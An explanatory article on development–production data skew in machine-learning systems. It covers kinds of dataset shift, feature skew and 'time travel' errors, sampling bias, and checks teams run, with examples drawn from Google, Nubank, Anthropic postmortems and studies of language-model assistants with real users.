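# Development–production data skew in machine-learning systems: how it arises and how teams detect it

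## What development–production skew is

Development–production skew is any difference between the data a team uses to build and test a machine-learning system and the data the system receives from its users, if that difference can make the test results misleading. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour largely from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They include spam filters, video rankings and assistants built on large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Development data are all the data a team uses to train, tune or test a system before release, including hand-written test prompts. Production data, or live traffic, are the inputs users send after release.

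The problem is older than language models. The 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, introduces it with the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. The book calls the problem "dataset shift", and *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists half a dozen other names for the same basic idea. Engineers often speak of training-serving skew, an older and narrower term for a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

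### From training to live use

A team that trains its own model starts with a collection of examples, each pairing an input with the right answer, or label. For a spam filter, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "not spam". The team sets part of the collection aside as a holdout, or test set. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on the remaining examples come close to the right ones. The team then runs the model on the holdout and counts the correct answers. If there are enough, the team puts the model into production, where it receives inputs that nobody has labelled.

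The holdout guards against memorisation, since a model could store every training email with its label and still fail on new messages. It does not protect against a flaw shared by the whole collection. If every email came from one company in one year, so did the holdout emails, and the model can score well on them but still classify other people's mail poorly.

In *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, Huyen (2022) writes that in most cases unseen data do not come from the same, unchanging distribution as the training data, although this is usually assumed. A distribution describes which cases can occur and how often each does. Huyen's reasons are that a finite dataset rarely matches the variety of real inputs and that the world changes after data collection ends.

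A test score measures a model's performance on one set of inputs, so it predicts performance for users only if their inputs resemble that set. Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview* warns that when they do not, performance can fall even if the model has not changed.

Take an invented support assistant for an online shop. Its developers test it on four types of request:

| Type of request | Share of test set | Accuracy in test | Share of live traffic |
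|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 50% | 95% | 40% |
| Delivery | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| Returns | 15% | 90% | 15% |
| Legal | 5% | 40% | 15% |

The overall test score is the average of the four accuracies, weighted by each request type's share of the test set: 47.5 + 27 + 13.5 + 2 = 90%. The team releases the assistant expecting 90% of its answers to be right. Staff later grade a sample of live answers and find that 80% are right. If each figure is based on 1,000 graded requests, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. To work out how much each cause contributed to the gap, the team needs a way to estimate live accuracy for each type of request.

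### Expected error and the three kinds of shift

Write x for an input, y for the right answer to it and f(x) for the system's answer. The loss L(y, f(x)) is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. (Where many wordings would do, as in a chat assistant, L can record whether a grader accepts the answer.) The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that input x arrives and that y is the right answer to it. The expected error is then an average over all such pairs:

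R = Σ L(y, f(x)) · P(x, y)

Moreno-Torres and colleagues write the same quantity as an integral, which with this loss equals the probability of a wrong answer. A test score estimates R under the development distribution, P_dev, but users experience R under the production distribution, P_prod. The researchers define dataset shift as the case where P_dev(x, y) and P_prod(x, y) differ.

A difference between development and production data does not always do harm. If returns requests replaced some of the shop's delivery requests, the distribution would change, but the assistant's average accuracy would not, because it is right 90% of the time on both. A shift lowers accuracy when it makes inputs the system handles badly more common, or when it changes what counts as a right answer.

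The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, where P(y|x) means the probability of y given x:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x) = P(x|y) · P(y)

The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) illustrates them with a spam filter.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Customers' emails turn out much longer than the training emails and come from another time zone, but length and time zone bear on spam exactly as before.
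- **Label shift:** P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Half of the training emails were spam, while only 10% of real email is. A typical spam message looks the same in both.
- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer. The strict definition also holds P(x) fixed. Spammers might adopt a new strategy that gives spam the features of ordinary mail.

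Language models are vulnerable to concept shift because their training text stops at some date. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 and asked which team Messi plays for. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain, which was once the right answer, over Inter Miami.

Label shift can make a classifier's positive predictions less reliable without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose a filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of good mail. Its accuracy is 95% whatever the proportion of spam. But if spam falls from half of all mail to a tenth, the share of flagged messages that are spam falls from 95% to about 68%, so nearly a third of the mail in the spam folder is good.

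The factor a team may treat as fixed depends on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems in which the input determines the answer. In credit card fraud detection, for example, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They reserve "label shift" for problems in which the answer determines the input, such as medical diagnosis, where a disease produces the symptoms. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms.

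The kinds are easy to confuse because a new mix of inputs usually changes the frequencies of the right answers too. Huyen describes breast cancer data with a larger share of women over 40 in training than in use, and counts this as both covariate shift and label shift. Under the strict definitions, it is only covariate shift. Suppose the risk is 2% for women over 40 and 0.5% for younger women (invented figures again). If 80% of the women in the development data are over 40, then 94% of the cancer cases there are in women over 40. If only 50% of the women in production are over 40, that age group accounts for 80% of the cases. The age distribution among cancer cases, which is part of P(x|y), has therefore changed, and label shift requires P(x|y) to stay the same.

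Both factors can change at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and so hard as to be impossible to solve. Later work has returned to some of these cases. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type of shift that includes both covariate and label shift, and cites criticism that assuming only one of the two is insufficient for common tasks.

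Some assumption is unavoidable, however. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows why with a classifier of cat and dog pictures. If the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and vice versa, the classifier is wrong wherever it used to be right, and inspecting the pictures cannot reveal the change. Any method that looks only at inputs can therefore detect a change in P(x) but not a pure concept shift.

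### Google's definition and its three gaps

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to practice at Google, defines training-serving skew as "a difference between performance during training and performance during serving", where serving means running the released model for users. Development–production skew is a difference in the data rather than in performance, so a team can have it for some time before noticing any change in how the model performs.

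Zinkevich names three causes of this skew. The training and serving pipelines, the chains of programs that carry data to the model, may handle the data differently. The data may change between training and serving. The model's output may also influence the data it later receives, which creates a feedback loop. Huyen's example is a recommender that ranks two songs almost equally. Users click more on the song they see first, the system treats those clicks as evidence of quality, and the song's small lead in the ranking grows.

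A feature is one input value that a model receives, such as a click count or a country code. Feature skew means that the same case has different feature values in development and in production, which happens when the two pipelines don't match. Distribution skew means that both pipelines compute the values the same way, but the values occur with different frequencies. Drift is change over time, either in the production data or in the correct answers for that data.

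To measure the skew, Zinkevich divides it into three gaps:

1. **Training data to holdout.** The model has met the training examples and has not met the holdout. Some gap always exists here, and it is not always bad.
2. **Holdout to next-day data.** If the training data run to 5 January, the next-day data start on 6 January. This comparison adds the passage of time. Again some gap always exists, but a large drop may mean that some features are time-sensitive.
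3. **Next-day data to live data.** The same example should give exactly the same result in the training environment and in the live system. A discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error.

The third gap is the easiest to act on because it should be zero, whereas teams must judge how large a drop to tolerate for the first two. Teams cannot detect a feedback loop from any of the three before release, since the loop begins only when the new model starts to influence what users do.

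The scheme also requires training data that comes from the product's own traffic, so that the holdout is at least a sample of what users did recently. A team that writes its test prompts before it has any users has no such sample.

### Systems whose makers train nothing

Many teams now build products around a finished language model from a provider. Some of these products are agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use. Fourteen of the 20 agents used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025, most of whom also reached their models through a provider's programming interface. Both groups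 of researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so the proportions are rough, but the arrangement is clearly common.

In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) argued that a problem similar to training-serving skew remains even without a training set, and called it development-prod skew. They wrote that the data a team tests on should mirror the data the system will receive in production, or accuracy there may suffer. They divided the skew into structural differences, which concern form, and semantic differences, which concern meaning.

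The expected error R depends on the system f and the distribution P, and its formula does not include the training data. A test score can therefore mislead whenever P_dev and P_prod differ, regardless of who trained the model inside f.

Test prompts have also taken over part of the role of training data. Developers reword their instructions until the test prompts produce the right outputs, and they use test prompts to choose between models. The engineers whom Pan and colleagues interviewed chose theirs by trying out the most powerful ones they could get. Because legal questions make up only 5% of the shop's test set, its team has had little occasion to refine the assistant's instructions for them.

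In 15 of the 20 cases, the team had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Skew can still mislead them, even without a test score, because the prompts their developers tried by hand are development data. Any conclusion from those prompts that the system works depends on users asking for similar things.

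In a language-model application, the user's message is only one part of the input x. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of a model's context. For the support assistant, the input includes the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions), any documents that a search step retrieves, such as the returns policy, and tool results, such as an order's status. A test that pairs realistic questions with tidy sample orders can therefore differ from production even if the questions match those that users ask.

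The kind of shift also depends on what the team includes in x. Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. If x is only the customer's message, this is concept shift, because the same question now has a different right answer. If x also includes the retrieved policy page, the input has changed, but each complete input still has the same right answer. A team can find the change in its logs if they record complete inputs, but not if they record only messages, because customers still ask the same questions.

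A team may know that its system is failing but not which part is causing the failures. Van der Maden and colleagues found practitioners who had collected evaluation results but could not use them to improve their systems, because they could not tell whether the failures came from the prompts, the retrieval step or the model.

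## The same input prepared differently in development and in production

When a team doesn't know which part of a live system caused a failure, it can take a single request and check whether the model would have received the same input in development. If not, the system has feature skew.

Development code turns a raw case c, such as a customer applying for a loan on a certain day, into a model input g_dev(c), and live code turns it into g_prod(c). If f is the model, y the correct output and L the loss, a test measures the average of L(y, f(g_dev(c))), while the average loss in production is that of L(y, f(g_prod(c))). Test results can therefore mislead even when the test set has the same mix of cases as production, if the two functions produce different values for inputs the model relies on.

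### Why there are two sets of code

Teams usually build training data in bulk, with a program that can run overnight, reading months of stored records and writing out perhaps millions of examples. A live system has to handle each request as it arrives. As Zinkevich points out, it must look up the data for each query separately, whereas bulk code can join tables in one operation. According to *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), teams often end up with two versions of the same calculation, with slow, flexible code for training and experiments and heavily optimised code for the live system.

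Different people often write the two versions of the code that prepares an input. Almeida's guide to practice at the bank Nubank names miscommunication between the data scientists who train models and the engineers who deploy them as the main cause of skew. In one of its examples, a data scientist meant the feature "num_transfers_last_day" to cover the last 24 hours, but the engineer counted from midnight. If a customer made four transfers yesterday evening and applies for credit at nine this morning, the value is 4 in training and 0 in production.

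Missing values cause similar problems. Almeida describes training code in R that records the size of an empty list as null, meaning "no value", while the production code in Java records it as 0. A model that has learned to treat null as a sign of a new customer may never receive a null in production.

A new feature is often missing from the stored training examples because they predate it, although the live system can compute it from current user activity. Breck and colleagues note that teams must then backfill the old examples by estimating the feature's value from other stored data, probably with entirely separate code.

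The two versions can also match at launch and diverge later. Suppose a shop's app starts to send dates as 05/03/2026 instead of 2026-03-05. The live code cannot read the new format, so it replaces the date with a default such as −1. The training code takes its dates from a database, so the change does not affect it. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on incidents at Google, includes outages in which someone changed the format of the live input without updating the model. The suggestions became less useful, and users clicked on fewer of them.

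These faults rarely produce an error message, because a model can compute an answer from almost any number in the right position. In an example from the O'Reilly guide, the live system treats a field containing a zip code as a cost.

### Time travel

Training code can calculate a feature correctly and still give the wrong value if it runs at the wrong time. Zinkevich warns about tables that change between training and live use, such as a table of click counts. When the live system chooses an advertisement, it looks up the number of clicks so far. If a team builds its training data from the same table weeks later, the count includes clicks made after the advertisement was chosen. Engineers sometimes call this error "time travel".

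Take two invented advertisements, A and B. On 1 March each has 100 clicks, although users click on A 10% of the time and on B only 1% of the time. (B has had ten times as many showings, but the model does not receive that number.) Over the next four weeks the site shows each one 18,000 more times. A gains 1,800 clicks and B gains 180. On 29 March the team builds training examples from the showings on 1 March:

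| Advertisement | Clicks when shown, 1 March | Clicks in the table, 29 March | Share of showings clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,900 | 10% |
| B | 100 | 280 | 1% |

From the later counts, the model learns that about 1,900 clicks means a 10% chance of another click and that about 280 means a 1% chance. The holdout comes from the same table, so the model does well there too. In April the site shows two new advertisements, C and D, which have the same appeal as A and B but only 100 clicks each. The model cannot distinguish them, and because 100 is much closer to 280 than to 1,900, it is likely to predict about 1% for both, when the true average is 5.5%. If it had been trained on the counts from 1 March, it still could not have distinguished them, but it would have learned the right average, and the team would have seen the model's weakness in the test score.

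The later count can even reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. If an advertisement still has no clicks on 29 March, then nobody clicked on it on 1 March. Predicting no click whenever the count is zero is therefore always correct in the training data, but it is useless in production, where every new advertisement starts at zero.

In an extreme case, a feature's value isn't known until after the model has to make its prediction. A credit model might be trained on the number of days until a customer's first missed payment, which nobody knows when the customer applies. Almeida advises teams to suspect this problem when a feature has values in training but is null for every live case.

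### The same fault in language-model applications

A language-model application also has code that assembles each input. The team's test script often has its own version of this code, and the two versions can differ in several places.

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A chat template determines where those markers go. A provider's interface normally applies the template, but a team that runs a downloadable model itself may have to apply it. If the test script joins the messages with plain line breaks and the live system uses the template, the model receives different text for the same conversation.

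The system prompt is easier to check, but it changes often. A developer may improve the shop assistant's live instructions and leave an older copy in the test script. The live code may also cut the earliest messages when a conversation exceeds the model's length limit, or a lower limit the team has set to save money. A customer who gave an order number in the first message then has to give it again. A test made of single questions won't reveal this problem because it never reaches the limit.

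Retrieval can reproduce the time-travel error. Suppose a customer asked about the returns period in January, when the shop accepted returns for 30 days, and the team runs the question in March against the current document index, which gives 14 days. The assistant will answer "14 days", and a grader using the January answer will mark this wrong, although the assistant read its document correctly.

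Tools often work better in tests than in production. A test might supply a sample order instantly, while the live order service sometimes times out. If the live code turns a time-out into an empty list, the assistant may tell customers that they have no orders. This is the confusion between null and zero again, because the code treats a failed lookup as a successful one that found no orders.

### Two Anthropic postmortems

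Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs that the company introduced in August 2025 in the systems between its Claude models and their users. The company runs these models on three types of hardware.

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to take in much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go astray.
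- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip occasionally gave high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- **Lost tokens.** A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software then picks from the likeliest. Parts of this software worked at different numerical precision and could disagree about which token ranked highest, so the best one sometimes dropped out. An earlier workaround had hidden a deeper fault, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause.

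These bugs changed the system f rather than the input x, so they are not strictly feature skew. But they broke the same assumption, that the system treats a case the same way in testing as in production.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting. The company says its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The drop in overall accuracy can also be too small to detect. A fault that makes the answers to 0.8% of requests wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, but on a test of 1,000 requests, the score of a system that is right 90% of the time varies by chance by about two points either way.

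Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems to catch faults such as the routing error.

Seven months later Anthropic published a second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time, two of the three causes were changes to the model's input. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude gradually lost its record of why it had taken earlier steps, and users saw it become forgetful and repeat itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated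 test and trial use by staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause.

On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company removed the line on 20 April.

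The other cause was Anthropic's deliberate decision in March to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but they could not show whether users would accept that trade-off. Users preferred the better results, so the company reversed the decision.

Many Anthropic employees had been using a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company said more of them would now use the exact public version. In both episodes, the company found the faults after users complained.

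### Comparing the same case on both sides

A team can check for feature skew directly by running the same cases through both the development and production paths. Breck et al. and Almeida describe essentially the same procedure.

1. **Log the live input.** The live system records exactly what the model received, along with an identifier and the time. The record should come from the last step before the model, because a log written earlier will not show a later truncation or conversion.
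2. **Rebuild the case.** The team runs the development code for the same cases. Almeida stresses that this requires a program that can generate training data for any range of dates on demand.
3. **Join the two records** on the identifier. The join should keep cases that appear on only one side.
4. **Compare field by field.** Categories and whole numbers should match exactly. Decimals need a small tolerance, since two programming languages may round differently.
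5. **Report a mismatch rate for each field**, which is the number of joined cases whose values differ, divided by the number of joined cases.

Large services can compare a sample, but both sides must choose the same cases. If each side independently takes a random 1% of a million requests, each has about 10,000 cases, and they share only about 100. Almeida recommends sampling by hash, in which a fixed formula turns each case's identifier into a number and both sides keep the cases whose numbers fall in the same range.

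Google offers a free tool for this comparison, TensorFlow's *tfdv.DetectFeatureSkew*. The user names the identifier fields, lists any fields to ignore and chooses how many decimal places to keep. The tool can also return a sample of mismatched pairs, which engineers need because they can rarely find the cause from the mismatch rate alone.

The way the values differ often does. The rates below are invented for a bank's credit model, but most of the patterns come from Almeida's guide:

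| Field | Mismatch rate | How the values differ | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to date | 71% | Null in development, 0 live | The two languages treat empty lists differently |
| Transfers in the last 24 hours | 34% | Live value lower, mostly in the morning | Live code counts from midnight |
| Settled purchases last month | 18% | Live value higher | Live code includes unsettled purchases |
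| Days until first missed payment | 100% | Live value always null | The feature uses future information |
| Account balance | 0.4% | Live value occasionally null | A service sometimes times out |

A feature with a lower mismatch rate can need attention more urgently than one with a higher rate. In one of Almeida's illustrations, a feature matches in about 90% of cases on one day and 60% on another, yet the average difference is larger on the first day because of a few extreme errors. Errors confined to the top percentiles of the differences suggest a brief failure, while a shift at every percentile usually points to faulty logic. A match rate that drops suddenly and stays low suggests that another team has changed a service the feature depends on. Almeida advises starting with the features that most influence the model and checking whether its predictions have moved too.

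Cases that appear in only the live log or only the development code's output reveal a different mistake. In Almeida's example, a bank trains a model on customers' first loans, and engineers later apply it to subsequent loans too. Those subsequent loans appear in the live log, but the development code never produces them. A join that discarded unmatched cases would hide the error.

A team can do all this before release by running the new model in shadow mode, where it receives live requests but nobody uses its answers.

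For a language-model application, the fields are the parts of the complete request, the model version and its settings. Comparing inputs is more reliable than comparing answers. Zinkevich's rule that the same example should give exactly the same result works for a model that always produces the same number from the same input, but a chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ even when nothing is wrong.

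### What the comparison misses

The team can compare only what it has logged. If a request crashes before the system logs it, it is missing from the comparison, and such requests may have the strangest inputs. Some systems log only the items that users saw, which Zinkevich mentions as a common pattern, so a team cannot check the input values for items its model rejected.

Bad identifiers can create false alarms or hide real faults. If an app assigns a new identifier each time it retries a request, one case may appear as several unmatched cases. If two requests share an identifier, the join may pair one customer's live values with another customer's development values.

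The most serious gap is that comparing the two sides misses errors they share. Zinkevich reports that Google Play, Google's app store, once had a table that nobody had refreshed for six months. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. If training and live code both read a stale table, every field matches. Breck and colleagues warn that a bug in a feature may be almost impossible to detect once it is in both training and test data. Teams can guard against this by testing the code against answers from an independent source. The O'Reilly guide suggests a "golden set", a collection of queries with expected responses written by hand.

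Teams that have no common identifier, or cannot rebuild old cases, can still compare summaries of each field, such as its average, minimum, maximum and share of missing values. This will reveal a field that is absent on one side, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the live value is one too high for half the customers and one too low for the rest, the average stays the same although every value is wrong.

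### Evidence from Google

The clearest measured benefit comes from another case at Google Play. *TFX* (2017), a paper by Baylor, Breck and colleagues on Google's machine-learning platform, describes it, and muratbuffalo (2018) quotes the passage in *Paper summary. TFX*. The team compared summary statistics from the live logs and the training data for the same day, without joining the two. A few features were always present in training but always missing from the logs, so the model had learned to use information it never received in production. When the team removed the skew, installs from the store's main landing page rose by 2%.

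That figure comes from an A/B experiment, so the fix is a much more likely explanation than an unrelated change in the store's business. But it is one result from one very large service, and the features were always missing. A feature that is wrong in 1% of cases would probably have a much smaller effect.

Zinkevich's main example of logging live features is YouTube's home page, where the team switched to training on the logged features. He reports "significant quality improvements" and simpler code but gives no figures. The example may also be unrepresentative, because companies have more reason to publish a fix that worked than one that made no difference.

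Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams about 28 recommended tests and found that preparing inputs differently in development and production had caused problems for many of the teams. They called the check for this training-serving skew "perhaps the most important and least implemented test", and said teams seldom implemented it partly because it is difficult.

### Three remedies and their limits

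According to Zinkevich, the best way to keep training and live use alike is to save the feature values the live system used and train on those instead of recalculating them. This removes discrepancies caused by computing features with two sets of code. It also keeps later values out of the training data, because the log records each value at the moment of use. Where logging everything is impractical, Zinkevich recommends logging a small fraction to check that the training and live values match.

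A team with no users has nothing to log. *Lessons from a Smiling Bot, II*, on coldattic.info, describes this problem in a student project to build a smile-detecting device. Its maker needed users' pictures to train a good model, but needed a working model before anyone would use the device. A new feature on an established service has no logged values either, so its team must backfill the old examples or wait for new logs. Logging also copies live errors into the training data. The model may adapt to a consistently wrong value, but when an engineer corrects the live code, the old examples no longer match the live inputs.

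A team that has to reconstruct old values can use a point-in-time join, which looks up each value as it stood at the time of the event. For an advertisement shown at 18:00 on 1 March, the join takes the latest click count recorded at or before 18:00, which would have given 100 for both A and B in the earlier example. This requires a table that keeps past values, but many tables overwrite the old value whenever a new one arrives.

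Teams can instead copy the table hourly or daily, which takes fewer resources. Zinkevich recommends this only for tables that change slowly, and notes that it does not completely solve the problem. If the table is copied each midnight, the count used at 18:00 is 18 hours out of date. Even a full history can give the wrong count if it records when an event happened rather than when the live system received it. A click at 17:59 that reached the live table at 18:05 would be included in the historical count for 18:00, but the model could not have used it at that time.

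Zinkevich advises teams to share as much code as possible between development and production. Bulk and live programs may have to gather data differently, but both can put it into the same readable structure, which one shared function then converts into the model's input. Zinkevich also advises against using two programming languages, since that makes sharing code almost impossible. Almeida recommends a feature store, a central system in which a team defines each feature once for both bulk and live use.

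Development and production can compute different values even when they share code. The same function will return different click counts if it reads the table on different days. A mistake in the function will affect both environments equally, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The two environments may also run different versions of the code, as Anthropic's staff and customers did.

For the shop's assistant, sharing code means the test script calls the same function as the live system to assemble the prompt, apply the template and shorten long conversations. This removes several of the differences with little work, but it does not make the test's documents and tool results more realistic.

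## Development data with the wrong mix of inputs

A test score can mislead if the test set has the wrong mix of cases, even when development and live code prepare every input identically. The shop's test set, for example, has too few legal questions.

Whether a sample misleads depends on how cases got into it. Write s = 1 for a case that enters the development data. If P(x, y) describes all the cases the system receives, then

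P_dev(x, y) = P(x, y) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

When every case has the same chance of entering the sample, the two selection terms cancel and the sample is representative, apart from random variation. If the chance depends only on the input, the result is covariate shift, and if it depends only on the right answer, the result is label shift. If some kind of case has no chance of entering, reweighting the remaining data cannot make up for its absence.

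### Sampling and weights

A team with more logs than it can process has to leave some out. Zinkevich warns against taking files 1 to 12 and ignoring files 13 to 99. If the files are in date order, for example, that sample covers only the earliest weeks. He recommends importance weighting, in which a case kept with probability p gets a weight of 1/p. A case kept with probability 30% gets a weight of 10/3, so that it also represents similar cases the team dropped.

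Suppose a site showed advertisements 10,000 times and users clicked 500 times, a rate of 5%. Because clicks are scarce, the team keeps all 500, plus a random 30% of the other 9,500 showings, which is 2,850. A model trained on this sample without weights would learn a click rate of 500 in 3,350, or about 15%. Giving each of the 2,850 showings a weight of 1/0.3 makes them count as 9,500, which restores the 5% rate.

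Weighting each kept case by 1/p works only if the team knows p, the probability that the case was kept. The result is also unstable when p is small. A case kept with probability 0.1% has a weight of 1,000, so a few odd cases can change an average substantially. If the team knows the live mix of inputs, it can use similar weights to estimate live accuracy from test results.

Teams can also inherit a sampling flaw when they reuse someone else's code. Zinkevich describes a pipeline built for What's Hot, a page on Google's former social network. The pipeline dropped older posts because the page ranked fresh ones. Engineers copied it for the network's main stream, where older posts still mattered, and the copy kept dropping them.

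### Data selected by the system itself

A video service might score a hundred videos for a user and show ten. Those ten get labels based on whether the user watches them, and the other ninety get none. This mismatch between the videos a model scores and the videos it serves is called scoring/serving skew. The model has to score all hundred next time, but it learns only from those it already rated highly. If it underrates cooking videos, users don't see them, so the logs contain no evidence to correct the low scores. A holdout set drawn from the same logs also lacks labels for the videos that weren't shown.

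Zinkevich imagines a system that predicts clicks on an app using only that app's history with the same search. It could match the existing system in A/B tests and still never show a new app, because a new app has no history.

A spam filter creates a similar problem. Users can label only the mail that reaches them, so the team's new examples of spam are the messages the filter missed. A model trained only on those would learn little about the ordinary spam that the old filter blocks. The team also can't see which good messages the filter blocked by mistake.

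Zinkevich's remedy is to mark a random 1% of traffic as "held out" and deliver all of it. These messages then become training data. If the filter normally blocks 75% of spam, it still blocks 99% × 75%, or about 74%. The cost to users depends heavily on how good the filter already is, as an invented service that receives 500,000 spam messages a day shows:

| Spam the filter normally blocks | Spam delivered, nothing held out | Spam delivered, 1% held out | Increase |
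|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 125,000 | 128,750 | 3% |
| 95% | 25,000 | 29,750 | 19% |
| 99% | 5,000 | 9,950 | 99% |

This is why Zinkevich considers the method less viable once a filter blocks 95% or more. A team that only wants to measure the filter can hold out far less, perhaps 0.1% or 0.001% of traffic, since ten thousand examples give a fairly accurate estimate. However, the table counts messages without measuring the harm they do, and one fraudulent message can do more damage than a thousand advertisements.

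Position on the page affects the labels too. As with the two songs that a recommender ranked almost equally, whatever comes first gets more clicks and so tends to stay first. To counter this in a ranking of apps, Zinkevich suggests giving the model the position as a feature during training, ideally in a separate term:

score = g(position) + h(app, search)

The position term can absorb the advantage of being listed first. In live use, the system must score the apps before ordering them, so it gives them all the same default position. Zinkevich warns against combining position with features of the app, because the app's own score would then include some of that advantage. The method also needs data in which the apps' positions vary. If one app has always been first and another always fifth, no model can separate appeal from position.

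Language-model assistants can shape their own data in the same way. If the shop's assistant handles legal questions badly, customers may phone instead. The logs then contain few legal questions, so a test set drawn from them makes the topic look unimportant.

### Prompts written by staff and by models

Before release, developers often write the test prompts themselves or have a language model generate them. Both methods tend to produce complete, well-spelled requests that fit in one message. To test a shop's support assistant, a developer might ask whether shoes bought on 3 March and worn once can be returned, and include the order number. A customer might type "shoes too small" and look for the order number only when the assistant asks for it.

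Zinkevich warns that employees are too close to a product to stand in for its users. Staff trials can catch obvious faults, but he recommends testing anything that looks nearly ready on paid members of the public or in a live experiment. Developers also like to collect hard prompts, which lowers the score. A hand-written test set can therefore overstate or understate live accuracy, and the people who wrote it may not know which.

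Prompts written by language models differ from those written by real users. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, compared real chatbot conversations with ones in which a model played the user. Real users typically used 34 words to convey each part of their request, while assistant models told to act as users used between 77 and 190. Real users revealed 56% of the request in their first message, while two of these assistant models revealed 70–77%. These figures exclude conversations in which the user sent only one message.

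### Medical advice with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much such differences can matter. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, most often a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

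| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and they were worse at naming conditions.

Only part of the gap comes from the inputs. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with participants, about 20 to 30 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 transcripts, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in just seven of those. The rest of the gap arose because people often failed to adopt a correct suggestion. More realistic test messages could have revealed the loss from the inputs, but not people's failure to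 adopt correct suggestions, since grading a model's answers does not measure what people do with them.

Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patients, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, but its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

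The data date from August to October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The participants were also acting out a scenario and did not have the symptoms themselves. Bean and colleagues left open whether better models would narrow the gap.

### Requests spread over several messages

People often leave out details at first and supply them later. To isolate the effect of this habit, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

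In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split across messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and may then build on that mistake.

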